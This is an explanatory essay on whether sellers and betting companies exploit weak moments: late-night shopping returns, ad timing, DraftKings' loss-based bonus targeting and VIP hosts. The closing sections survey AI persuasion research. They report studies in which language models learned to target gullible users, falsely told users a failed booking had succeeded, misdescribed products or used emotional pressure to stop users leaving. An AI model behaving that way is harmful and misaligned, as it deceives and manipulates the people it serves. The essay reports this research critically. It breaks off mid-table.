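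Night shoppers may simply be different people, so for their last check Gong and colleagues used propensity score matching, which pairs each night order with daytime orders that resemble it on the recorded characteristics, then compares their return rates. Four versions gave gaps between 1.12 and 1.49 points, averaging 1.30. However, matching can only balance what the researchers measured, and they didn't have the customers' ages, incomes or sleeping habits. Matching also didn't balance price very well. In the version with published details, the night orders were more expensive than the daytime orders before matching, but cheaper than the matched daytime orders, which averaged ¥395.

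Gong and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully rule out the possibility that people who stay up late are more prone to regret at any hour. Comparing the same customers' day and night orders would have been more convincing, as was the comparison of Swedish nurses who worked both shifts. People probably regret late-night orders slightly more often, by less than one percentage point outside the big sales, but nobody knows how much of the difference is due to tiredness.

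### What a midnight rule would catch

Suppose Dana's assistant paused every online order she made between midnight and 6 a.m. and asked whether she was sure. The retailer's data give a rough idea of how often this would help an average customer. Night orders were 9.1% of the total, and customers returned 7.03% of all orders because they no longer wanted them, so:

7.03 = (0.091 × night rate) + (0.909 × day rate)

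If the return rate is 1.36 percentage points higher at night than by day, customers return about 8.3 of every 100 night orders and 6.9 of every 100 daytime orders. If the assistant paused 100 night orders, customers would have kept about 92 of them anyway. They would have returned about seven of the others even if they had ordered by day. The hour would account for between one and two returns, assuming it causes the whole gap. If the gap is 0.82 points, the smaller estimate, the assistant would have to pause about 120 orders to reach one that the customer regretted because of the hour.

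The rule would also miss most regret, because night orders produce only about 11% of the "no longer want it" returns. A pause might still help prevent the seven returns that have nothing to do with the hour, but it would help about as much at noon.

Returns probably miss a lot of regret, because people keep things they wish they hadn't bought when returning them is a nuisance or they have already opened the box. The retailer's data can't show how much, but suppose that customers return only one regretted order in four, whatever the hour. They would then regret about 33 of every 100 night orders and 28 of every 100 daytime ones. The rule would look better, because the late hour would account for five or six regretted orders in every 100, but two-thirds of the interruptions would still affect purchases that people were happy with.

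Some returns also have nothing to do with poor judgement. Yicai Global's *Online Sales of Women's Clothing in China Come Under Threat* quotes a seller who says that shopping platforms show customers similar, often cheaper, products right after they order, and that many then change their minds. A customer who returns a dress because she found the same one for less may well say she no longer wants it.

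A customer who returns a purchase also undoes most of the harm, at some cost to the retailer. That cost gives retailers a reason to care about regret, and Gong and colleagues advise them to hold their big promotions between 8 p.m. and midnight instead of at midnight. Dana's bookmaker has no such reason, because customers can't return a losing bet.

### What shoppers tell companies

Late-night shopping looks much worse in company surveys. In PayPal's *Browsing For a Bargain After Bedtime?*, 25% of Australian night-time shoppers said they were more likely to buy impulsively late at night. Shoppers also reported spending more than they had planned (22%), buying something they later regretted (18%), and receiving parcels they had forgotten ordering (16%).

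These are percentages of people, not purchases, so someone who has bought 200 things at night and regretted one is part of the 18%. PayPal also gives no equivalent figure for the daytime, when people presumably buy things they regret too, and its "late night" starts at 9 p.m. Most of PayPal's respondents (86%) agreed that tiredness makes it harder to think clearly, so they may blame the hour for a purchase they would have made anyway. The announcement doesn't give the sample size, and it recommends PayPal's own buyer protection.

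Another survey, by the discount-code website CouponFollow, has a more basic problem. Retail Brew's *3 in 4 Americans make impulse purchases while late-night shopping* reports that 75% of respondents had made an unplanned purchase during a late-night shopping session, but puts the figure at 58% for Gen Z, 57% for millennials, 46% for Gen X and 47% for baby boomers. Those groups can't average 75%, so either the figures come from different questions or some of them are wrong.

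Adobe's *Impulse, intent and income* (2025), based on a survey of just over 1,000 Americans, reports instead that "early birds" were 31% more likely to buy on impulse than people who shop in the evening. Early birds shop between 4 a.m. and noon, according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. Adobe's "night owls", who shop between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., spent the most per year ($3,684) and were the most likely to respond to urgent, limited-time offers. But they made up only 9% of shoppers, or about 90 people if that figure describes the sample, and they may spend more just because they shop more.

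Adobe's survey is more useful as evidence of what sellers want to do. The company sells software for analysing customers, and it suggests that retailers build separate groups for "late-night buyers and payday-driven shoppers" and target them with campaigns. Adobe and PayPal both gain if people believe that the hour matters, because Adobe sells the means to exploit it and PayPal sells protection.

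Zhou's *Quantitative Analysis on Late-Night Impulse Buying Among Young People* surveyed 113 people aged 18 to 25 about how late they usually stay up and how quickly they decide what to buy. Those who stayed up later reported deciding faster, but this could be because impulsive people go to bed late. Zhou didn't ask whether they regretted those quick decisions.

### Choosing the moment for an advert

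Gong and colleagues didn't record whether a seller had prompted any of the orders, so their study can't show whether a message at midnight does more harm than the same message at noon. Field experiments on advertising come closer to testing this, because the company controls who receives the advert and can see who buys.

The most striking study, *Mobile Ad Effectiveness* (Andrews, Luo and colleagues, 2016), took place on the underground trains of a large city. The researchers worked with a phone company that could estimate how crowded a train was from the number of active phones on it. The company sent adverts to 14,972 randomly chosen passengers. With fewer than two people per square metre, 2.1% bought what the advert offered, compared with 4.3% when there were five people per square metre. The company couldn't randomise how full the trains were, but the result held when unexpected delays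 or street closures suddenly filled them.

Andrews and colleagues' explanation is that people in a crowd retreat into their phones and so notice the adverts. Crowding can also make people anxious, so this could look like a moment of weakness. The products, however, were digital services such as video streaming, according to *In a maddening subway crowd?* (2016), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society that published the study. A passenger stuck on a packed train has a better reason than usual to want something to watch. If she would make the same choice when calm and facing the same journey, the advert has met a need, as the umbrella seller does in the rain.

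Purchase rates would rise under either explanation, so they can't show which is right. Timing can also increase the number of regretted purchases without affecting anyone's judgement. Suppose that 7% of buyers regret their purchase, however crowded the train. For every 1,000 adverts, the crowded train produces 43 purchases instead of 21, and so about three regrets instead of one and a half. It also produces about 20 more purchases that people don't regret.

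Shops have tested timing on a much larger scale. *In-Store Advertising with Digital Signage* (Herhausen, de Jong and Grewal, 2025) pooled 237 field experiments involving 30 million shoppers. Screens above the aisles played an advert as a trolley approached, and the researchers matched each trolley to its till receipt. On average, the adverts made people 8.1% more likely to buy the product, so if 100 shoppers would have bought it anyway, about 108 did. The effect was stronger later in the day, which the researchers link partly to lower self-control. But the receipts don't measure self-control, and the effect was also stronger at weekends and in good weather, when people are probably more relaxed. Evening shoppers may also be different people with more time to look at a screen.

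In *Mobile Time-Based Targeting*, Phang, Luo and Fang (2019) also started from ego depletion. They used a field experiment and a survey to test whether adverts for a mobile internet service work better when the benefit they stress suits people's state of mind at that time of day. Matching the two persuaded more people to sign up. Marketers can use this result whether or not willpower runs down, since people can have good reasons to want different things from their phones at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. People also don't always respond most when they are tired. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which social media posts got 8.8% more clicks in the morning than in the afternoon, and 11.1% more than in the evening.

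Weather is another test, because it changes people's moods without tiring them. In *Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness*, Li, Luo and colleagues studied mobile promotions sent to more than six million people. The promotions were for video streaming and e-books in 344 Chinese cities, according to INFORMS's *Sunny, rainy, or cloudy*. Compared with cloudy days, customers bought more and faster when it was sunny, and less and more slowly when it rained. If low mood generally made people easy to sell to, rain should have helped the sellers, especially since the products were for use indoors. However, rain is a much milder cause of sadness than the film clips in Lerner's experiments, and a good mood can also impair judgement.

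In an experiment on investing, Engel and Spann (2025), in *Weather, Devices, and Investments*, found that bad weather lowered people's mood, which made them less likely to invest, particularly on their phones. But it also left them with fewer other things to do, which made them more likely to invest. An advertiser who saw only the total response could not tell the two effects apart.

Sellers sometimes do best when they give people time to think. *Mobile Targeting* describes an experiment with text messages promoting an event. Among people far from the venue, the odds of buying were 9.5 times as high when the message came the day before the event as when it came the same day, and 71% higher than when it came two days before. People who have to travel need time to plan, so a seller who messaged them only on the day of the event would have lost most of those sales.

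These experiments show that timing can make a large difference to sales, but not that it works by exploiting weakness. To test that, a retailer could send the same offer to randomly chosen customers at midnight or noon, then compare how many in each group bought something and how many later returned it. The retailer would need to avoid the big sales and ask customers who kept their purchases whether they regretted them, since some regret never leads to a return. If the midnight group bought more but regretted the same share of their purchases, the midnight offer would mostly be reaching people when they had time to shop. If they also regretted a larger share, that would be good evidence that the timing itself does harm.

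## How do gambling companies choose whom to message, and when?

Gambling companies could run an experiment like that more easily than any retailer, because every bet, deposit and withdrawal goes through the customer's account and the company decides when to send each offer. But bookmakers have little reason to publish what they learn, and the messages are private. *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024) reports that Australian regulators complained they couldn't monitor marketing they never see. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from former employees, lawsuits, test accounts and one randomised trial.

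### From a betting account to a message

The company starts with Dana's account record, which shows what she bets on, how much, at what hours, how often she pays in or withdraws, and which offers she has accepted. Its software uses the record to sort customers, perhaps just by how much they bet, or by how they are likely to respond to a promotion. It then picks an offer, such as a free bet, better odds, or a deposit match, in which the company adds credit equal to what the customer pays in.

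Finally, the trigger for a message could be a sporting event, such as a match that starts in an hour, or something the customer has done, such as losing a bet, withdrawing money or not betting for a week. Companies targeting moments of weakness would mostly use the customer's behaviour, but there is better evidence for messages timed to sporting events. Hing and colleagues interviewed people from 12 betting companies, who said they sent more messages before weekends and major events and tailored them to customers' profiles.

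The same researchers surveyed 1,015 Australians who bet online at least once a fortnight. Respondents typically received emails, texts and app notifications from bookmakers, each weekly or fortnightly. About half of the 678 messages that participants forwarded to the researchers promoted an inducement such as a bonus bet.

Respondents with gambling problems, or at moderate risk of them, reported receiving more messages than other respondents. This doesn't show that the companies were looking for people with gambling problems, because a company that messaged its busiest customers most often would reach many of them anyway.

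For *Pushing Addiction* (2025), the National Consumers League, an American advocacy group, tested how betting affects the number of notifications a user receives. Staff opened accounts with FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM on two iPhones. They placed 12 bets of $12.50 on one phone and never opened the apps on the other after setting up the accounts. Over four weeks, the betting phone received 93 notifications and the other received 15. Notifications to the betting phone increased after the first bets and stayed frequent in the final week, when staff had stopped betting.

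The phone used to place $150 of bets got roughly six times as many messages as the other phone. Both phones were on during the year's biggest college basketball tournament, which largely coincided with the test, so the tournament can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may be due to the tester opening the apps, which she had to do to place a bet.

Of the 108 notifications, 100 contained advertising. About 15% promoted parlays, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win, although the tester had never placed one. FanDuel's app turned on notifications without asking. None of the three apps seemed to let iPhone users turn off only the adverts, so stopping them would also stop alerts about logins and withdrawals.

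### Scoring customers by what they will lose

In September 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation into how DraftKings, one of the largest American betting companies, chose which customers to offer bonuses. The newspaper interviewed about 40 former employees and obtained internal research and messages, according to a news report by 方 (2026), *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*. The investigation described a 2023 model that scored the company's online casino customers on how much money each promotion would make them lose, and customers with the highest scores got more of the bonuses (summarised in Tupikova, 2026, *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses*).

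Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes Jayden Butts, the former data analyst who tested the model on real customers. He said the core question was, "Is this person going to give us more than we're ..." Each week, the software used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", an economics term for how strongly people respond to a change, usually in price. DraftKings marked customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and gave them fewer incentives.

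The reasoning behind such a score is roughly:

gain from a promotion = extra money the customer is expected to lose because of it − cost of the promotion

To see why this differs from rewarding the biggest gamblers, suppose that customers lose 10% of what they bet. That is close to the American average for sports betting in 2025, when people lost nearly $17 billion of the nearly $167 billion they bet. Suppose also that the company is considering giving each of two customers a bonus that would cost it $10.

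| Customer | Bets without the bonus | Bets with the bonus | Extra expected loss | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $500 | $520 | $2 | −$8 |
| Responsive | $50 | $400 | $35 | $25 |

The steady customer is worth more to the company before any bonus, but the bonus would be wasted on him. The responsive customer gets it because it makes her bet eight times as much. She may have decided to enjoy an evening at the casino now that part of it is free, or she may be unable to stop once she has started. She would get the same score in either case, so a model like this could favour people with gambling problems even without any information about addiction.

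Such a model can help a company choose whom to message, but a weekly score can't pick out 00:40 on a particular night. A wild week might raise Dana's score the next week and make her more likely to receive a free bet, while a separate rule decided when she got it. The company could therefore exploit a lasting vulnerability without timing its messages to moments of weakness, and an assistant that only looked for suspicious timing would miss it.

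Two former DraftKings employees said that when they warned that this kind of targeting might exploit problem gamblers, they were told not to add protections. Another former employee, Jake Shannin, worked on a model to predict which customers would need an intervention. He said even simple rules could do better than guessing, but the company cancelled an early 2025 meeting where his team was going to present the model. Two former employees said the company also shelved two other attempts to build something similar.

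Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, said that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because they had found that it "wasn't evidence-based". Her objection has some merit, since a prediction can be "better than guessing" and still often be wrong. Predictions about bonuses are also easier to check, because the company soon sees whether the customer bets more. But a company worried about weak predictions could have used them cautiously, for example by withholding bonuses from customers who seemed to be at risk, so that anyone wrongly flagged would have missed out on a free bet.

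Kalani also said that DraftKings' tools were no different from those that other companies use to attract customers, and that people who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. She is probably right about the tools, since any retailer prefers to send vouchers to people it might persuade to buy. But her point about entertainment applies only to customers who bet within their means, and the elasticity score, as the former employees describe it, doesn't measure whether they do.

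### What regulators and lawmakers did next

Within days of the investigation, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed sportsbook in the state uses AI (Tupikova (2026), in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Commissioner Paul Brodeur found the report disturbing but noted that the same kinds of technology are common throughout retail, according to 方. DraftKings rejected any suggestion that its marketing was unfair or targeted customers improperly. Maine, which has no rule on AI in gambling, said it was monitoring the technology's use (Tupikova (2026), in *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*).

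New York went further on 9 October, when its gaming commission formally proposed two rules that had been in preparation for months, as Pearson (2026) describes in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. One would make companies check in with customers who cross set thresholds for risky betting, as New Jersey already does. The other would ban companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers.

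The ban would apply to a model like the one at DraftKings, but it might do little about timing. A company wouldn't need AI to send a free bet to anyone who has lost more than $200 tonight, because a single line of ordinary code would be enough. A rule against sending promotions within a day of a heavy loss would address that case more directly.

In November, DraftKings answered questions from three Democratic members of Congress. It denied targeting likely losers but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). The denial is hard to assess without those figures. Because the odds favour the house, nearly everyone who keeps playing casino games is likely to lose, so a company can rank customers by how much money a bonus will bring in without thinking of that as targeting losers. It would be more informative to know how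 much of DraftKings' bonus money goes to the customers who lose the most.

A proposed class action in Massachusetts alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then sends them promotions to make them bet more (Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*). The complaint doesn't independently confirm the former employees' accounts, and even if the allegation is true, the practice may not be unlawful.

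### VIP hosts

Betting companies give some of their most valuable customers a personal contact, usually called a VIP host. Hosts hand out credits, gifts and tickets, and keep in touch by email or text. Customers may also tell their hosts things that aren't in the betting record. If Dana had a host, she might mention that she was behind on her rent or had promised her sister she would stop betting.

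The best-documented case is a psychiatrist named Fischer. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) reports that she asked a host for "some VIP love". The host added a $500 bonus to her account and wrote, "Hope you can get hot!" Later that month, he asked her to check in once a week to see if she qualified for more promotions and credits. Fischer was paying for her gambling with savings, retirement funds, personal loans and credit cards.

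Fischer later sued DraftKings. In her complaint, reported in Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addict*, she says she joined its VIP programme in December 2022, then made 446 deposits between 1 January and 2 April, nearly five a day, and lost more than $153,000. She also says she emailed her host in early January that she should perhaps "quit gambling completely".

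According to Fischer, the credits continued after she said this. The Wall Street Journal's *They Were VIP Gamblers With Betting Problems. Now, They're Suing DraftKings* reports that they totalled about $36,000 in the first four months of 2023, nearly a quarter of what she says she lost over roughly the same period. When she asked whether the company gave loans because she was struggling to pay her mortgage, her host did offer her resources for problem gamblers. DraftKings replied that loyalty programmes are common in many industries, that its own follows best practice, and that it gives players tools and education to support responsible play.

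Two men in Pennsylvania have sued the hosts themselves, alleging that the betting companies paid each host according to how much the men lost. They also say that a DraftKings host kept sending one of them offers after he had excluded himself from online gambling. The journalist Danny Funt, quoted in *Landmark Lawsuit*, highlighted an allegation that a host had called a perk an "emergency". If hosts do earn more when their customers lose more, they have a personal reason to contact customers at the worst moments, whatever the company's policy.

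Loevy's *DraftKings NY Complaint* (2025), filed in New York in January 2025, alleges that about 96% of sports betting customers lose money, and argues that most would leave if the company didn't work to keep them. This exaggerates how unusual gambling is, because most people who go to the cinema also end up with less money, and many go back. However, gamblers, unlike filmgoers, may go back in the hope of recovering what they lost.

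In August 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking FanDuel how many VIP customers had tried to cut back or close their accounts and received exclusive perks instead. The question isn't evidence that this happened. According to Sport Resolutions, FanDuel has told Blumenthal that its programme gives "an enhanced level of customer service to a small cohort of customers".

In Pearson and Alcantara (2026), *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, the reporter Jake Pearson describes testing DraftKings' VIP scheme on himself. Over ten weeks he copied the betting patterns of a problem gambler and lost $10,000. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by raising his bets to chase his losses. The next day, he received an email inviting him to a "VIP Showcase", a trial for the VIP programme. The first responsible-gambling prompt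 he saw that week was required by law and unrelated to how he was betting, and he clicked "I Understand" and continued.

DraftKings has said it already follows New Jersey's thresholds for identifying customers at risk. One threshold is $10,000 in deposits within a set period, and a man who loses $1,800 in a night can easily stay below it.

Pearson's test is good evidence that a gambling company can court someone as a valued customer the day after he shows a classic sign of problem gambling. It is weaker evidence that Pearson's loss prompted the invitation, because he had also been betting large amounts all week and the company might have sent the same email if he had won $1,800.

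### What happened when the messages stopped

It is hard to establish whether this marketing does harm just by observing customers. Hing and colleagues sent bettors a short survey every 48 hours for two weeks and collected 4,020 responses. With each extra message from a bookmaker, people placed more bets, spent more and reported more harm. But keen bettors get more messages, and companies send more before big matches, when people would be betting more anyway.

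Matthew Rockloff led a randomised trial that avoids this problem. The researchers recruited people willing to stop receiving direct marketing from their bookmakers, then asked only some of them to opt out and provide proof that they had. Everyone reported their bets, spending and gambling harms, such as feeling distressed about gambling, every 48 hours for two weeks. The 2024 report lists 99 people in the group that opted out and 150 in the comparison group. The version published in the journal *Addiction* covers 227 people, mostly men, with an average age of 45, according to the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*.

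The people who opted out of the messages placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms than those who kept getting them. Spending fell by more than the number of bets, which suggests that the average bet was also about a fifth smaller.

These effects are very large for something as simple as unsubscribing, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones in a bigger study. Betting sums vary enormously, so a few heavy gamblers can change the average in a group of 99. Participants also knew which group they were in. Turning off marketing in several accounts could make people think harder about their gambling, or report less of it because the researchers seemed to expect less. If some people who were asked to opt out never did so and left the study, those who remained may have been more organised.

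Two weeks is also a short time. Someone who misses their free bets might return to the apps in the third week, or the habit might keep fading.

The sample may be less of a problem for judging what an AI assistant should do. People willing to turn off betting adverts aren't typical gamblers, but they are probably similar to people who would ask an assistant to do it for them. For those people, the trial is the best available evidence that direct marketing causes harm, and it is far stronger than the evidence on late-night shopping in the previous sections.

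However, the trial varied only whether the messages came, not when. The group that opted out stopped receiving the Saturday lunchtime offers as well as any that came at midnight or just after a loss, so we can't tell from the results which of them caused the harm. When Hing and colleagues asked bettors how messages influenced them, the most common answers included being reminded to bet, betting more, and betting on impulse. A reminder probably works at any hour. If most of the harm comes from reminders, an assistant that held Dana's free bet until the morning would help her much less than one that deleted it.

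A third group that received all its usual messages 12 hours late could have separated these effects. If that group had bet as little as the people who opted out, timing would explain most of the harm. If it had bet as much as the people who got their messages on time, timing would hardly matter.

### Do the messages come at weak moments?

People usually suspect midnight messages because problem gamblers often play at night. An older study of account data, by the consultancy PwC for the charity GambleAware, linked play between midnight and 4 a.m. to problem gambling. This makes late play a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the hour makes people gamble more recklessly. Someone with a severe gambling disorder may bet at all hours. If their bets were spread evenly round the clock, a sixth would fall between midnight and 4 a.m., even if they were no more reckless then than at other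 times.

The link also concerns when people play, not when companies message them. Of the 108 notifications the NCL recorded, only about 2% arrived between midnight and 10 a.m. The betting phone got most of its messages between noon and 2 p.m. and between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m.

Around nine of the 100 adverts came between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., the only hours when the SAFE Bet Act, a bill before Congress, would allow them. At least seven of those nine must have arrived before midnight, but the companies still sent fewer adverts per hour between 10 p.m. and midnight than their average for the active part of their day. This evidence suggests that the companies timed their adverts around the sporting calendar and ordinary waking hours.

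This count comes from one tester with new accounts and small bets. Companies might treat a customer who regularly bets at 1 a.m. differently, especially if their software learns when each customer tends to respond. But this is the only count of its kind here, and it does not support the idea that betting companies generally save their offers for the middle of the night. A rule against gambling adverts after midnight would have blocked at most two of the notifications the tester received.

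It is more plausible that companies message people just after a loss, but this is hard to prove. Betting apps now take bets during a match on things like the next point in tennis or the next pitch in baseball. Pearson was in the middle of a two-hour spree of 64 tennis bets when DraftKings sent him a promotion headed "BET & GET", which offered to boost his profits if he bet on tennis.

The promotion's timing alone does not show that the company was encouraging a man who was out of control, though it looks that way. He was placing a bet about every two minutes, so if he lost half of them, he was losing one about every four minutes. A promotion sent at a random moment during the spree would also have arrived within minutes of a loss. The message may have gone to thousands of customers because the French Open was on.

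A better test would use two accounts that place equal bets on opposite sides of the same match, so that their histories differ only in who won. If the losing account consistently received more offers that night, or got them sooner, the company would have to be reacting to the loss. An organisation like the NCL could do this fairly cheaply, but it would need many pairs of accounts and a way to keep the companies from noticing.

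Naman Jawaid, a recovering gambling addict who once bet an average of £2,000 a day, told the University of Bristol that bookmakers would entice him back with a free bet if he hadn't bet for a few days. According to Defector, a former FanDuel employee told CBS News that the company used customer data to target people who were taking a break. The head of an industry group replied that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel offers customers tools to limit their betting and deposits.

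The NCL's tester also got an offer after trying to leave. After she withdrew her money from the apps, FanDuel offered to match her next deposit, up to $50. The offer was open for nearly three days, so delaying the message overnight would have made little difference.

Many kinds of companies write to customers who have stopped buying, and most of those messages are harmless. A customer who hasn't bet for a week could be on holiday, have lost interest or be trying to quit. The account record may look the same in each case, so a company that sends everyone the same free bet will tempt some people who are fighting a craving, even if it doesn't mean to target them. Dana's assistant might know the reason, because she could have told it that she was trying to stop. A VIP host sometimes knows too, and Fischer says that in her case the credits kept coming.

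## What does AI add to the persuader's side?

A VIP host can find out that Dana is behind on her rent by talking to her. Human hosts are expensive, but AI could give every customer something like one, at any hour. To do the job well, it would have to infer what state a customer is in, learn when she tends to respond, and adapt its arguments to her replies. A system may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, software can learn when to message Dana without ever talking to her, and a persuasive chatbot may have no data showing that she has just lost £200.

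### Inferring how someone feels

Software can infer a person's state by comparing what it observes with earlier examples in which the state was known. In text, the clues might be phrases like "I can't believe I've done it again", or messages that get shorter and angrier. In speech, they include pace, pitch and pauses. A betting app can detect when a customer bets larger amounts and waits less time between bets. The software turns these clues into a probability, such as a 30% chance that the customer is chasing a loss.

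These two examples of software designed to respond to users' emotions come from a health app and a chatbot study, not from sellers. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* describes an app for American office workers that used sensor data and the workers' own reports to tailor its prompts to their behaviour and emotional state. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers instructed one version of ChatGPT's voice mode to "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right", which required the model to pick up emotion from the conversation. Neither example shows how often software identifies a user's emotional state correctly.

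However, a persuader can tolerate many mistakes. Suppose 10% of the customers online are chasing a loss, and 6% of them would accept a free bet, compared with 2% of everyone else. If the company messaged customers at random, 2.4% would accept. If it messaged only those its software flagged as chasing a loss, and a third of those flags were correct, about 3.3% would accept, an increase of nearly 40%. The wrong guesses cost the company almost nothing, because those customers mostly ignore the message.

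### Learning when to send a message

A company can also find good moments without inferring anyone's feelings. *Horizon* (2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a reward when things go well, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. For each notification, Facebook's software estimated Q, the total future reward it could expect from an action, given what it knew about the person and the notification. In simplified form, it sent the notification if:

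Q(send) − Q(drop) > threshold

If someone was going to open the app anyway, the two values would be close and the software would drop the notification. Like DraftKings' weekly score, this rule is meant to identify people whose behaviour a message will change, but it can do so for each message. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies similar methods to the frequency and spacing of notifications.

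Suppose a bookmaker rewards its software for the money that customers lose in the hour after an offer. At first, the software sends free bets at all sorts of moments, recording the time, the customer's results that night and how long ago she last bet. After 1,000 offers at each of three kinds of moment, the results might look like this:

| Moment of the offer | Customers who deposit | Company's gain, at £25 each | Customers who later regret it |
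|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon | 20 | £500 | 4 |
| Just before a big match | 60 | £1,500 | 12 |
| Late at night, after a loss | 60 | £1,500 | 40 |

The software would stop sending offers on quiet afternoons and send more at the other two moments. It would have no basis for favoring the match over the loss, because its records don't include the last column. It would only need to detect that a recent loss predicts a deposit, even if nobody had programmed it to look for distress or given it a measure of distress.

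Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model can learn to target susceptible users without being instructed to. They took a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely, and rewarded it when simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up. Some of these users described temptations, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

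Blocking the bad behaviour sometimes made it subtler. In another test, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter such lies out of the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The researchers had given the 2% of simulated users a lasting vulnerability by making them gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The same training should work with any clue that predicts a reward, including the hour or a recent loss, but this experiment didn't test temporary states. Because the users were simulated, it shows what training can produce but doesn't measure how often companies' systems behave this way.

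Training models to sell can also change what they say. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that models trained to win sales from simulated customers began to misdescribe the products. In *EvoEmo* (2025), simulated sellers optimised for profit came up with high-pressure tactics, such as threatening a price rise unless the buyer committed "within the next 5 rounds". Dana's free bet, which expires in 30 minutes, applies similar pressure.

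Moments of weakness may be worth exploiting even if they pass quickly, because they can recur. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that brief weaknesses are less useful to a company. In its economic model, a platform learns which products look better than they are, and AI benefits consumers if the false impression is short-lived but harms them if it lasts. According to *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the platform has little time to exploit an impression that fades quickly or a buyer who soon discovers the mistake. But a company would get repeated chances with Dana, who may regret Saturday's bets by Sunday and still be just as easy to tempt after the next loss, especially if she underestimates how much she will want her money back.

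### When the user says goodbye

The clearest case of AI acting at a chosen moment comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Many of these apps earn more when people stay longer. Users often say that they are leaving, so the software doesn't have to infer it from tone of voice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot.

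To test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o chat as the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell themselves. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37.4% of replies to the farewell used emotional pressure. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some had the character physically stop the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure. This suggests that companion chatbots can avoid the behaviour, though the replies alone don't show whether the other companies asked for it or the models learned it in training.

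De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned the companion's reply to the goodbye. People who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. People who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Needy or controlling replies also kept people longer. Curiosity and anger helped explain the effects, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of those who kept talking, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

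Part of the effect may be that the polite goodbye gave people nothing to answer. A comparison with a harmless question, such as "Same time tomorrow?", would show how much the emotional pressure added. The experiment also varied only the message, not its timing. Everyone had just said goodbye, so the same teasing line might have held people just as well five minutes earlier.

Saying goodbye may not be a moment of weakness either. Someone who has decided to go to bed may be thinking clearly, and many participants kept replying out of politeness. The company gains by acting then because it is about to lose the user, whether or not her judgement is worse than usual.

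### Arguing with the customer

A text from Dana's bookmaker can make only one pitch. If she replied to a chatbot that she had lost enough for one night, it could suggest a smaller stake, mention a team she likes, or agree with her and try again later. The model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it can adapt its next pitch to each objection. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one experiment in which conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message, as one would expect, and another in which a written paragraph worked just as well.

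AI can have a large effect on shopping choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to push them. Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

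But it is less clear that the chatbot harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 instead of their book, people the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep the book as people who had used the search page. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by around five percentage points. Most of those who had kept it still wanted it, which is roughly what the calm-state test requires.

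Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI could move people towards worse options. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions that were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

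| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
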